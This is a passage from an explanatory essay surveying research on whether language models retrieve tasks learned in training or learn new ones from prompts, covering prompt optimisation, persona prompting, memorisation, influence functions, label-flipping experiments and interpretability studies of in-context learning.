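The prompt for the first of these tasks began as one line telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary of what the first search found. GEPA turned it into a page of advice. The new prompt includes, for example, the point that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the next query should name that region. Like Zhong and colleagues' soft prompts, this prompt passes on information from the examples, but a person can read it.

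The prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B also worked, unchanged, on a different model, raising the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 mini itself raised it to 65.2. This transfer is easier to explain if a prompt contains useful advice about the task than if it is only an address in one model's collection of programs, since there would be little reason to expect such an address to work so well in another model.

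An early experiment with computer code is a clearer case of a prompt supplying missing knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write programs for a recently introduced type of AMD chip. GPT-4o had up to ten attempts to correct its errors, but its programs used on average only 4.25% of the chip's capacity for vector calculations. GEPA could look up passages in technical manuals while improving the prompt. One of its prompts raised the figure to 26.85%, even though GPT-4o had no access to the manuals when using it. The model still needed to know how to program, but the prompt probably contained facts about the chip that the model could not have worked out.

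### Expert roles

Telling a model "You are an expert economist" teaches it no economics. On the task-selection view, the prompt could still help by selecting a more knowledgeable speaker for the model to imitate.

The evidence that giving a model an expert role makes its answers more accurate is weak. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions, with and without expert roles. Another model, which was not told which answers came from which prompts, scored them out of five. The most elaborate method, which chose a suitable role for each question, raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, at 4.05 without a role and 4.01 with one.

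Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0% with a brief role and to 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a role shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Roles often helped on tasks that depended more on behaviour than on knowledge. Telling a model that it was a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests it refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

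A broader study was more favourable to expert roles. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks with objectively correct answers. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Most of the roles were a single sentence, which may partly explain the difference, since Hu and colleagues found that longer roles did more damage.

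These results fit the view that a role selects a way of answering that the model learned in training. They count against the stronger idea that a model has better knowledge that it uses only when asked to be an expert. Perhaps posttraining has already taught it to give the best answer it can.

Irrelevant details had larger effects. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. They reported the worst result from each group of names and colours, which exaggerates the typical effect, but a model that understood the question should not lose that much accuracy because of such details. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA search for harmful additions. It found a prompt with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%.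 The model could still do the mathematics, but in most cases it copied out the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of giving its answer.

### Hints that change the right answer

Some changes to a prompt's wording should change the answer. If a curve passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1), its height at x = 2 could be anything. If someone adds that the curve is a straight line, the height must be 2, and if they add that it is y = x², the height must be 4. A model that uses such a hint is responding as a person who understood it would.

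Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, tested this with several models, including versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. They showed each model a few points from an unknown function and asked it to predict others without writing out any reasoning. They named the correct type of function in some prompts and a wrong type in others. Compared with no hint, correct hints made the predictions more accurate and wrong hints made them less accurate. Adding more correct details helped further, but saying only that the function was "nonlinear" made little difference.

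Lei and Cooper say that the hints act as "effective priors", although they do not claim that the models perform Bayesian inference. This fits task selection, because the training data surely included straight lines and sine waves. It also fits the claim that prompts supply missing information, because the points alone did not determine the answer. A hint can do both, and this experiment does not separate the two effects. It shows that some of what people call sensitivity to wording is a sensible response to new information.

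Another of their results is closer to what Chollet had in mind. When the models predicted all the points in one reply instead of each in a separate prompt, their predictions formed smoother curves but fit the given points less well. Asking for the points together adds no information about the function, but each prediction becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the curve.

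## Do answers go beyond the training text?

### Word-for-word copies

Language models sometimes copy their training text. Most can continue a famous speech or poem word for word from its opening line. They also memorise obscure text. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, including phone numbers and long random identifiers used in software.

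A random identifier is a clear case of retrieval, because no procedure can work it out. A string of 32 characters, with 16 possibilities for each, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that produces the right one must have stored it. With ordinary prose, a match is good evidence of copying only if it is long. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage gives each correct next token a probability of 0.5. It would reproduce four tokens in a row one time in 16, but fifty tokens only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A model that has memorised the passage, and gives each token a probability of 0.99, would reproduce all fifty about 60% of the time.

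An answer can also depend on training text without repeating its wording, as when the model rewords a fact. A search for matching phrases will miss such cases, so researchers have to estimate which documents influenced the answer.

### Tracing answers to documents

The obvious way to find out whether a document shaped an answer is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. For a large model, that would take a full training run for every document. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without any retraining:

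1. Imagine giving one document slightly more emphasis in training, and estimate how the model's weights would move.
2. Work out how much that movement would raise or lower the probability of the answer.
3. Do this for every document, and rank the documents by their effect.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how this works. Suppose training minimizes the average error on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, where the error for each number is half its squared distance from θ. Training then sets θ to their average, 3. Giving the 6 a little more emphasis, ε, moves θ to about 3 + 3ε. Each number starts with an emphasis of 1/3, so removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/3. The estimate is then that θ would fall to 2, but it would actually fall to 1.5. The estimate is rough because the 6 is a third of the data, a far larger share than one document among billions.

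The general formula is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

Here ∇L is the slope of the error on the document, H (the Hessian) describes how the total training error curves as the weights change, and ∇f is the slope of whatever we want to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. In the example, if we want to explain θ itself, ∇f and H are both 1 and ∇L is 3 − 6, which gives the 3 in 3ε. For a model with seven billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and covers only the feed-forward networks.

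Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare how models answer factual and reasoning questions. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model got 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving linear equations. The researchers chose types of reasoning question that the models got right at least 80% of the time. For each question, they ranked 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the models' pretraining data.

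They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. For factual questions, they found the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Both times, the reasoning steps were in separate documents.

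The documents that influenced answers to reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for finding a slope, such as a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. The correlation also mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, although some of it came from the way the models laid out their working.

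We would expect this if the models had learned a procedure from many examples. The text-retrieval view could still be right if the answers to the reasoning questions were missing from the sample, so Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for them. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found steps of the working in documents that ranked outside the top 500, so the text was there but had little influence. For the slope and equation questions, they found only three such steps. The evidence that available answers had little influence on the models therefore comes mostly from arithmetic.

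The sample was also a small part of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues admit that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. It would also be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

With the larger Cohere model, the top documents had a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes the opposite, that memorised output should depend on a few documents and more general abilities on many. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, and that the Cohere result might also be noise. Either way, the concentration of influence does not seem to be a reliable sign of copying.

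### How far to trust the tracing

Later research gives some reason for caution about EK-FAC, the influence-function method Ruis and colleagues used. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares it with other ways of tracing output to training data. In one set of tests with distracting documents, EK-FAC scored 0.10 or less on a measure of finding documents, while BM25, an ordinary keyword search, scored at least 0.94. On another measure in the same tests, EK-FAC scored 1.00. If influence functions can overlook a relevant document, the failure to find answers to the reasoning questions is weaker evidence that the model went beyond its training text. But the same method did find many of the answers to the factual questions.

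Keyword search has the opposite weakness, since a document can resemble an answer without having influenced it. To test for this, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) trained nine models further on an invented encyclopedia, so the models couldn't have learned its facts elsewhere. They added decoy articles on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. The best existing search method scored 37.3 out of 100 for getting the right document into its top ten, and their own method scored 52.2. So even with invented facts, a tracing method may miss the source about half the time.

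In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) try to trace a model's answers back to its training documents. They train the model slightly towards an answer, and slightly away from it, and measure which training documents become easier or harder for the model to predict. They report better results than earlier methods but still call tracing a fundamental open problem.

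Researchers can control what a model trains on instead of tracing its answers back to the training text. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained on abstract, structured data before they saw any ordinary text, and this helped them learn language, code and mathematics afterwards. The data contained procedures but almost no facts about the world, so it could not have helped by supplying text to copy. This supports Ruis and colleagues' conclusion that models learn procedures as well as facts, though it doesn't show which of the two a particular answer depends on.

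### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A model that has learned a general procedure should still succeed when a detail of the task changes. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 with 11 tasks, each in a familiar version and at least one altered version.

One of the tasks was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits go from 0 to 8 and the left-hand column counts nines instead of tens. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same as in base 10. To add 35 and 46, we start with the right-hand column, where 5 + 6 makes eleven. That is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 82. A model that used base 10 instead would answer 81.

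A model might get base-9 sums wrong because it can't interpret the term "base 9". Wu and colleagues therefore also asked the easier question of which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 18 is followed by 20. A model that gets this right but the sums wrong has interpreted the instruction correctly but failed to apply it to addition.

Other tasks used an imaginary programming language, ThonPy, which is Python with list items numbered from 1 instead of 0. In chess, the models had to determine whether an opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. They also had to find chords on a guitar with unusual tuning, and write code that drew objects upside down without a rotation command.

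The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions. This puts them between a model that could only repeat answers it had seen, which should have done very badly on the altered tasks, and one with fully general procedures, which should have done about equally well on both versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual rules. Similarly, GPT-4 could decode some letter shifts but not others.

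People also make more mistakes in base 9, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the models were reciting. The altered rules also weren't completely new. Several programming languages number lists from 1, and Wu and colleagues note that base 9 is not a novel idea and that they did not try to ensure their variants were absent from the training data.

Reasoning models such as o1 have done much better on comparable tests, though they still struggled with the disguised Blocksworld problems. Those tests also gave the models the rules.

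### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The player has to try moves to learn what they do, guess the aim and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer moves than the median person ARC Prize had tested. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

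Astra turned its observations into rules and used its own shorthand to keep track of each game. In one game, its notes included the current level, which way a hub was pointing and the lengths of several mechanisms. Correct notes for a game with unfamiliar rules could not have come from an existing page about that game, so the text-retrieval view cannot explain this kind of success.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepted that this was impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed the evidence that the system builds symbolic models of its surroundings, but said nobody yet knew how robust that ability was. He expected it to work best where software can check the answers, and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Those limits would make the ability less useful, but they would not mean that the solutions were copied from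 the training text.

The later models had different weights and more training, which may have included practice on similar games, so the rise from March to November doesn't show what prompting can do. But the same model's score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes it observations and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. A second harness preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second, both at maximum effort.

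OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the earliest observations once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's ARC-AGI-3 score from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new one.

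*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes sharply between the harness and the model, but the second harness mostly gave the model back its own earlier work. If "prompt" includes a model's previous output, these comparisons are about the prompt. The weights stayed the same, and the model did far better when it could build on its earlier work. The extra text did not come from a person who knew the solution.

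### A proof that nobody had written

Proofs of open problems are another test. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2009.

The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and then averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

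f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. The same goes for x₂. According to the conjecture, if the polynomial has low degree and its value varies much, some bit has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are.

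This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer answers yes to a question about a string of bits is a polynomial of this kind. If the quantum computer reads the string T times, the polynomial's degree is at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate the probability by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, until the probability hardly depends on the unread bits. The proof means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

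PSI's research system ran many copies of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. The proof checker Lean accepted it, and in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says that human experts have read and understood it. The existing literature contained proofs of special cases and at least one incorrect proof of the whole conjecture, so copying from it would not have produced a correct proof.

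As with ARC-AGI-3, it is hard to say how much the prompts contributed. The model had been trained extensively, the run lasted for days, and PSI's software organised the work. Aaronson says he doesn't know what role that software played compared with the model. A checker also lets a system discard any number of failed attempts, though it can't make up for a model that generates no promising ones. If a proof took 50 steps with ten plausible choices at each, a system guessing blindly would have 10⁵⁰ combinations to try.

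An earlier case is closer to ordinary prompting. In September 2025, Aaronson described getting help from GPT-5 with a proof in quantum complexity theory, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. The model's first answer was wrong. After Aaronson explained how he knew, the next answer was better, and a few more rounds gave him something he could use. His corrections gave the model information that it lacked or had failed to use. He didn't compare this with simply asking again, so some of the improvement may have come from more attempts.

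### Known techniques in new combinations

Defenders of retrieval can reply that the new proofs recombine known techniques, as Kambhampati does when he says models combine steps they have learned from examples. PSI's own account partly supports this, since it says the proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer, and others. Four researchers who studied the proof told PSI that it "draws on and extends several lines of work".

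But anyone who makes this reply accepts that the proof as a whole was new, and so gives up the claim that models output only what their training text contained. Choosing the pieces and fitting them together was the hard part, since specialists in the field had failed to do it for 17 years. The word "extends" also suggests that some of the pieces had to change. Human mathematicians build on earlier ideas too, so recombination doesn't distinguish the model's work from theirs.

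The reply is harder to apply to a result from later that month. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method, and computer scientists have looked for the smallest possible exponent since the late 1960s. OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. A model that favoured the most common answer among experts would have tried to prove that instead. Aaronson had also expected that proving any exponent above 2 would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science. So even if the proof uses only known techniques, at least one leading expert had not thought they would be enough.

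## Do examples in a prompt identify a known task or teach a new one?

### Wrong labels that did little harm

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that correct labels in a prompt's demonstrations mattered much less than one would expect. The researchers gave six models, the largest of them GPT-3, classification and multiple-choice questions after 16 demonstrations. They compared prompts whose demonstrations all had the correct label with prompts where they had drawn each label at random from the possible ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". The models clearly did better with correctly labelled demonstrations than with none, but replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases.

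The researchers then changed other parts of the demonstrations to find out what they contributed. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models chose answers in the ordinary way. Models shown only inputs or only labels did about as badly as models shown no demonstrations. Using more than eight demonstrations made little difference. So the demonstrations seem to have provided the kind of text to expect, the possible labels and the answer format to models that could already identify positive reviews.

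The task-selection view predicts this, and Min and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location. They say the models weren't learning the task in the strict sense of picking up the relation between inputs and labels, but were learning it in a looser sense that includes adapting to the labels and the format.

Some effects were much larger than the average. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. Random labels are also a weak test of learning, because with two possible labels about half of them are correct by chance. Suppose that each correct label doubles the odds that the labels have their ordinary meaning, and each wrong one halves them. Eight correct and eight wrong labels would leave the odds unchanged, so even a model that took every label into account would keep using the ordinary meaning. A better test uses labels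 that consistently support a different rule.

### Flipped labels and meaningless ones

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by swapping the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the swap would keep its usual score, and one that adopted it would score below 50%.

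When the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had always given the opposite of its usual answer, so it followed the new labels most of the time but not always. Small models hardly changed their answers. The GPT-3 models dropped to about the level of guessing but no lower, which means that the flipped labels disrupted their usual answers without getting them to follow the new labels. This is compatible with Min and colleagues' finding that random labels barely affected models, because the models they tested, the largest of which was GPT-3, came from a generation that could not follow flipped labels either.

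A model could still follow flipped labels by combining two familiar tasks, judging a review and then giving the opposite answer. Wei and colleagues therefore also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", words unrelated to the reviews. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On two harder datasets, some smaller models were no better than chance, while the largest Codex model, code-davinci-002, scored over 80%. The link between "foo" and "negative" existed only in the prompt, so the models that did well had learned something from it, though possibly only new names for categories they already had.

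Another of their tests removed the familiar categories as well. The inputs were lists of numbers, and the labels followed a linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. Large enough models could do this too. As with linear regression, the models may have learned how to find such a rule in training, but they got the rule itself from the prompt.

How far a model follows its demonstrations also depends on posttraining. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, the same model after training on instructions, never fell below chance. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, however, when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Training on instructions had apparently improved its ability to learn arbitrary labels, but had increased its reliance on the ordinary meanings of familiar labels even more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning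 in language models* (2023) reversed the loss of the ability to follow flipped labels by training models on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels. The models became much better at following flipped labels, although that training had included none.

Small models may be unable to learn flipped labels from examples in a prompt. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' answers matched the flipped labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, about the same as guessing. The paper also reports that the models never overrode the labels' usual meaning, but this isn't evidence, because the measure counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.

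### Identify the chain, or count

A large model's training text is so vast that it is hard to tell whether a given task appeared in it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) avoided this problem in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* by training small transformers on tasks they had generated themselves.

Each task was a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states, so a ten-by-ten table of probabilities described it completely. The researchers drew K tables at random, then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from those K chains. They tested it on sequences from the same chains and from new ones. The transformer could do well on the training chains by storing the K tables and identifying which one generated the sequence, but to do well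 on new chains it had to estimate the probabilities from the prompt.

Four strategies were possible, because a network could also use more or less of the information in the sequence:

| | From how often each state occurs | From which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a stored chain, then use its table | Quick to learn, but confuses similar chains | Best on the training chains |
| Count what happens in the prompt | Ignores the current state | Best on new chains |

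Suppose that a network has stored two chains. After state A, the next state is B with probability 0.9 in one chain and 0.5 in the other, and otherwise it is C. The prompt shows A three times, followed by C each time, and then ends with another A. The chance of three Cs is 0.1³ = 0.001 in the first chain and 0.5³ = 0.125 in the second. If both chains were equally likely at the start, then

p(first chain | prompt) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.125) ≈ 0.008

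p(B next) ≈ 0.008 × 0.9 + 0.992 × 0.5 ≈ 0.50

A network that simply counts has seen B after A in none of three cases, so it predicts B with probability 0. The counting rule in the study is a little more cautious, because it adds one to the count for every state:

p(B next) = (times B followed A + 1) / (times anything followed A + 10)

With ten states, this gives 1/13, or about 0.08. If C followed A a hundred times in a row, the counting network's estimate would fall to 1/110, but the retrieving network's would stay at 0.50. The evidence would be overwhelming that neither stored chain was right, and the retrieving network can use only those two. If the sequence did come from the second chain, though, the retrieving network would have the right answer after three observations, while the counting network would still be far off.

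### How the networks did it

To find which parts of the trained networks mattered, Gibson and colleagues cut one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They found two quite different circuits for the strategies that rely on which state follows which.

Counting relies on an induction head, a pair of attention operations that researchers had already found in language models. The first layer attaches to each state a copy of the previous state. The second layer finds the positions where the attached copy matches the current state and averages the states at those positions. In the sequence A C B A C A, the final A matches the two positions where the previous state was A. Both contain C, so the head predicts C. This procedure does not depend on which chain produced the sequence.

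Retrieval also begins by attaching to each state the one before it. A feed-forward network then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole prompt. This average, called a task vector, indicates which chain probably produced the sequence. The last feed-forward network combines it with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. To check this, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network's predictions switched to the first chain's table.

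This is much like adding a function vector to a large model. But in a simplified version of the retrieval circuit, the same design could also handle new chains, as long as the vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and training included enough chains. So a vector that carries a task may point to something stored, or it may be a description the model worked out from the prompt.

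### Two thresholds

Whether a network counted or retrieved depended mostly on K, the number of chains it was trained on. Every network started by counting how often each state occurred. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then learned to identify the chains it had stored and did poorly on new ones. With more, the induction head appeared quite suddenly and the network could predict new chains as well as old ones.

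Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold as a race between memorising the chains and forming an induction head. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer as the number grows. Whichever circuit is ahead has more influence on the output, so training improves it further and does little for the other. Two experiments support this. Slowing the development of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain raised it tenfold. With K at 94, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed the induction head early or never formed it.

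With between 94 and about 7,000 training chains, a network that had learned to count could later go back to retrieving. Training rewards accuracy only on those chains, and retrieval needs less evidence than counting to predict them well. With 128 chains, an ideal retriever was close to its best after about 100 states, while an ideal counter needed around 10,000 to become comparable. As training continued, the network could therefore reduce its error by gradually storing the chains, but this made it worse at new ones. A test halfway through training, before this decline, would have correctly found that the network could learn new chains from a prompt.

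Above about 7,000 chains, the network seems unable to store them all and goes on counting indefinitely. That figure is extrapolated from how long networks took to fall back as K increased, and a different method put it nearer 5,000. The main limit appears to be the last feed-forward network, which turns task vectors into probabilities. Removing one layer from this feed-forward network in the simplified circuit cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

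The exact thresholds apply only to these tiny networks, but the general finding carries over: the same architecture can identify a known task or learn a new one, depending on the variety and length of its training. The text used to train a language model contains far more kinds of sequence than these experiments did, which should favour methods that work on new kinds, but some tasks are so common in that text that storing them would help.

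These networks learned to count transitions in training, but the probabilities they use for a new chain come from the prompt. If selecting a task includes estimating those probabilities from the prompt, the task-selection view is compatible with a prompt teaching a model something.

### Two kinds of attention head

Large models also seem to have separate parts for task recognition and task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for these parts in six models with 3 to 34 billion weights. Following Pan and colleagues (2023), they define task recognition as working out which labels are possible, and task learning as working out which label goes with which input. "Recognition" is narrower here than in the rest of this dispute. A model that has only recognised the task can limit its answers to "positive" or "negative",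 but can't work out which one fits a given input.

Each possible label has a vector in the model, and a head makes a label more likely by pushing the activations towards it. Yang and colleagues gave each head two scores:

recognition score = length of the part of the head's output that lies along the label vectors

learning score = push towards the correct label minus average push towards the others, divided by the recognition score

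For example, suppose "positive" is (1, 0, 0), "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and the correct answer is "positive". A head whose output is (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of √18, or about 4.2, but a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head whose output is (1, −1, 0) has a lower recognition score of √2, or about 1.4, but a higher learning score of 2 / √2, also about 1.4, because it raises "positive" and lowers "negative" by the same amount.

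In real models, different heads scored highest on recognition and on learning. The recognition heads moved the activations towards the set of possible labels, and the learning heads then turned them towards the correct label. The learning heads also attended more to the text of the question, as we would expect if they were matching it to a label.

Induction heads were associated more with recognition than with learning. The top tenth of them ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for recognition and only at about the middle for learning. This seems to conflict with the Markov chain study, in which an induction head allowed a network to learn new chains, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. When a prompt labels film reviews, each label follows the same colon, so a head that looks up what followed earlier colons finds and copies every label in the prompt. In a Markov chain, the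 head looks up what followed the current state earlier, which is exactly the information the network needs.

The scores are calculated using the correct answer, so they show which heads push the model towards it but not where the information came from. A head could favour "positive" because the demonstrations paired that word with similar reviews, or because the model had already learned the word's meaning in training. Experiments that use "foo" and "bar" as labels are better at separating these two explanations.

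### Instructions, demonstrations and task vectors

Function vectors from instructions and from demonstrations come from mostly different attention heads, which fits poorly with the idea that the model stores one entry for each task. Davidson and colleagues found that adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the benefit came from adding a larger vector.

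They also took instruction vectors from posttrained models and added them to the pretrained versions of the same models. This raised accuracy substantially in three pretrained models, nearly to the level the vectors produced in the posttrained versions. In the Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. The pretrained models that improved must already have been able to do the tasks, but they lacked a reliable way to get from a written instruction to doing them, which posttraining had supplied. The tasks were simple, such as naming a country's capital, and simple tasks are the most likely to be in the weights already.

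In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), Li, Campbell and colleagues studied when such vectors form. They took the activations at the last token before an answer, usually a colon, and inserted them into a prompt that contained only a question. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, this restored much of the accuracy that demonstrations give, and vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better. Activations from most other tokens did not work, even though a simple classifier could identify the task from them. So a model's activations can contain information about which task it is doing without being able to make it do that task.

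The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a short list. The models improved at these with more demonstrations, but even with 32, the extracted vector recovered less than half of their accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires keeping track of a running state, which the models may not compress into one vector. This result fits poorly with the idea that a single vector can retrieve each task. But it doesn't show that the prompt taught the models to count, since they may already have had a counting procedure that one vector can't trigger.

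### Giving familiar words new neighbours

A prompt can also change how a model represents words it knows well. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They moved around the grid at random, one step at a time, and listed the words they passed. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only this list as its prompt, without the grid, and the model had to continue it with a word next to the last one on the grid.

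The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot showed no clear pattern after a short list, but after a long one the words formed a slightly distorted copy of the grid. In a version that used a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in a later layer, matching their positions in the ring. No training text could have contained this arrangement, so the model got it from the prompt.

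To measure the change, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of linked words:

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², summed over all linked pairs i and j

Suppose that "apple" links to "car" and "car" links to "bird", and that each word's activation is a single number. If "apple" is at 0, "car" at 5 and "bird" at 1, the energy is (0 − 5)² + (5 − 1)² = 41. Moving "car" to 0.5 lowers the energy to 0.5. In the experiments, the energy fell as the list grew and reached its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise steeply. This order suggests that the model found the structure first and then used it.

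Llama's accuracy did not rise as it would if the model simply found the last word earlier in the list and copied the word next to it. With *n* words and a context of length *l*, a given word has appeared with probability 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, so a copier's accuracy should follow that curve. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then much faster, which also did not fit a similar curve for a copier that needs to see a word twice.

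Pretrained meaning sometimes persisted alongside the new arrangement from the prompt. Earlier research had found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. When the prompt linked the days in a scrambled order, the usual circle remained in the two directions of greatest variation, and a ring in the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With a long enough list, the model's predictions still followed the scrambled order. Similarly, flipped labels can change a model's answers while it retains the usual meaning of "positive".

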